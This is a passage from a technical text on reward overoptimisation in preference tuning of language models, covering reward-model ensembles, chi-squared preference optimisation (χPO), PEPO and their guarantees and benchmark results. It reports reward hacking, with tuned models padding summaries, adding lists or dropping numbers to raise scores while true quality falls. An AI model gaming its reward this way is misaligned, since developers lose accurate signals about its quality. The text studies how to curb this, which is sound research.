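Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. After tuning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, up from 8% in the comparison data, where judges had shown no preference for them. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, since making fewer claims reduces the chance of a false one. Every ensemble member gave higher rewards to responses with these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the data, where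 all members extrapolate in the same direction.

Adding members to the ensemble does not remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average to zero, the result of tuning on the mean of k members approaches the known-reward optimum at a rate of 1/√k. If the members share a bias, the tune approaches the best model for the biased reward instead. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about measurement, that disagreement among judges carries information about their individual errors but not about an error they have in common.

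Using models from different companies does not necessarily help either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of the model in training and three models from other families. The reward on school mathematics problems became smoother, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the average verdict kept improving. A pessimistic rule, which would have penalised disagreement, might have delayed the decline, but only if the four evaluators disagreed about the wrong answers.

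### Chi-squared preference optimisation

A different approach penalises responses for being rare under the reference model, without estimating any variance. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a second penalty to the KL term, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]²

Apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence is the coverage coefficient C(π). If each response has a separate score with a squared error of about 1/(M · π_ref(y)), and the errors are independent, then the estimated mean reward of a model π has a variance of about C(π)/M. Penalising the chi-squared divergence therefore penalises uncertainty about the tuned model's mean reward.

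Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Under the KL penalty, the best model satisfies r = β · log z + constant, which is the relation DPO uses. With both penalties, it satisfies

r = β · (z + log z) + constant

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) replaces log z in the DPO loss with the link function z + log z and clips very large reward gaps. The rest of the training procedure is the same as in DPO.

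The extra z matters mainly for large changes. At β = 1, making a response 100 times as likely as before requires a score 4.6 above the constant under the KL penalty alone, and 104.6 above it with both penalties. When rewards span a range R, a response can become up to about e^(R/β) times as likely under the KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β times as likely under χPO. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

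The running example shows the effect with the wrong rewards of 0, 1 and 4 and no estimate of their uncertainty:

| β | mean true reward, KL only | probability of c, KL only | mean true reward, both penalties | probability of c, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.247 | 0.500 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.895 | 0.602 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.793 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.290 |
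| 0.05 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.571 |

The mean true reward peaks at about 0.80 near β = 0.17 with both penalties, but never exceeds 0.51 with KL alone. Overoptimisation still happens with both, but at a much lower β and more gradually. But the extra penalty also restrains good changes. When the true reward is known, χPO reaches only 0.631 at β = 0.5, compared with 0.825 under KL alone, so the developer needs a smaller β to move the model as far.

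### What the chi-squared guarantee requires

Let ε² be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. By the inequality in the section on coverage, the learned reward overrates the tuned model by at most √C(π̂) · ε on average. The chi-squared penalty on the same model is about β · C(π̂)/2, which grows faster. The difference between them is therefore limited:

√C(π̂) · ε − β · C(π̂)/2 ≤ ε²/(2β)

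The net harm from overrating is at most about ε²/(2β), however far the tuned model has moved. A KL penalty cannot cancel the overrating in this way, because it may grow only like the logarithm of C.

Huang and colleagues use this to bound the loss in mean true reward relative to any chosen model π. Up to constants, the loss is at most √C(π) · ε + β · C(π) + ε²/β. The error ε shrinks like 1/√M, so with a suitable β the loss shrinks like √(C(π)/M). The comparisons need to cover only the model the developer hopes to match. The bound is also on the mean true reward itself, whereas most earlier bounds are on the KL-regularised objective.

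The proof assumes that the comparisons come from the reference model, that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the language model can represent the best solution. The bound on the loss includes a factor of e^(2R), and the best β depends on the target's coverage, which is unknown. A β chosen without knowing the coverage still gives a guarantee, but with C(π) in place of its square root. If judges' preferences do not come from a single reward, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a near-equilibrium policy from coverage of the equilibrium alone, which is a serious limit for prompts on which people disagree.

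### Tests of the changed link function

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| β | passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
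| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when training goes on too long or β is too small. Using the same β for both methods favours χPO, because it restrains χPO more. On this evidence, a developer who tuned β and the stopping point carefully for DPO would have gained little by switching to χPO.

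*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) later tested χPO on larger models and on data that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The data came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by many language models, including GPT-4. At its best checkpoint, χPO beat the starting model 70.7% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 82.8% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, according to an AI judge. DPO with an added loss for imitating example answers reached 69.7% and 72.4%.

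Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, did better, with 76.1% and 87.2%. It splits the comparisons into two or three parts, trains a DPO-style adapter on each, and favours responses to which every adapter gives a high probability. PEPO doesn't require knowing where the responses came from, although the proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses with no shared features. But the developer has to run several models together for every answer, so PEPO suits only the last stage of training. Adding more adapters eventually hurt performance because each had less training data.

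These results support χPO as a usable method, but they do not replicate its advantage over plain DPO because the comparison did not include plain DPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the theory to labels that are corrupted or altered to protect privacy.

### When a correction is worth its cost

The correction makes little difference when β is large. At β = 2 in the running example, the variance penalty raises the mean true reward only from 0.488 to 0.499, and all the ensemble rules approach the mean as β grows.

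For DPO on a fixed set of comparisons drawn from the reference model, χPO is a precaution that adds almost no computation and makes the choice of β and of the stopping point less critical. It is a poor fit when the best answers are rare under the reference model but judges have compared many of them, because it penalises rare answers even where the reward is well known.

An ensemble is worth using when the developer needs a low β and some scores are much less reliable than others. A reasonable first attempt is to train several output networks on a shared model that already works as a reward model. If they all give high scores to responses that people dislike, members from separate pretraining runs may differ more in how they score those responses. If those members also give them high scores, the developer needs new comparisons that include the disliked responses.

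When new comparisons can be collected, the optimistic score can help choose which responses to label, because a response with a high but uncertain score is worth showing to judges even though it is a poor one to reinforce. This may not improve on random selection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Caution early in training may also fail to prevent reward exploitation later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that reasoning models kept closer to their reference during training on fixed data could exploit the reward more when they later trained on fresh responses.

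Whichever method the developer uses, they need to check the estimated variance on the tuned model's own responses. They can do this with the same human comparisons that show whether a tune has moved beyond its data, by grouping the pairs by estimated variance. If low-variance responses lose to ordinary ones much more often than their scores predict, the penalty is missing important errors, and lowering β further will make those errors worse.
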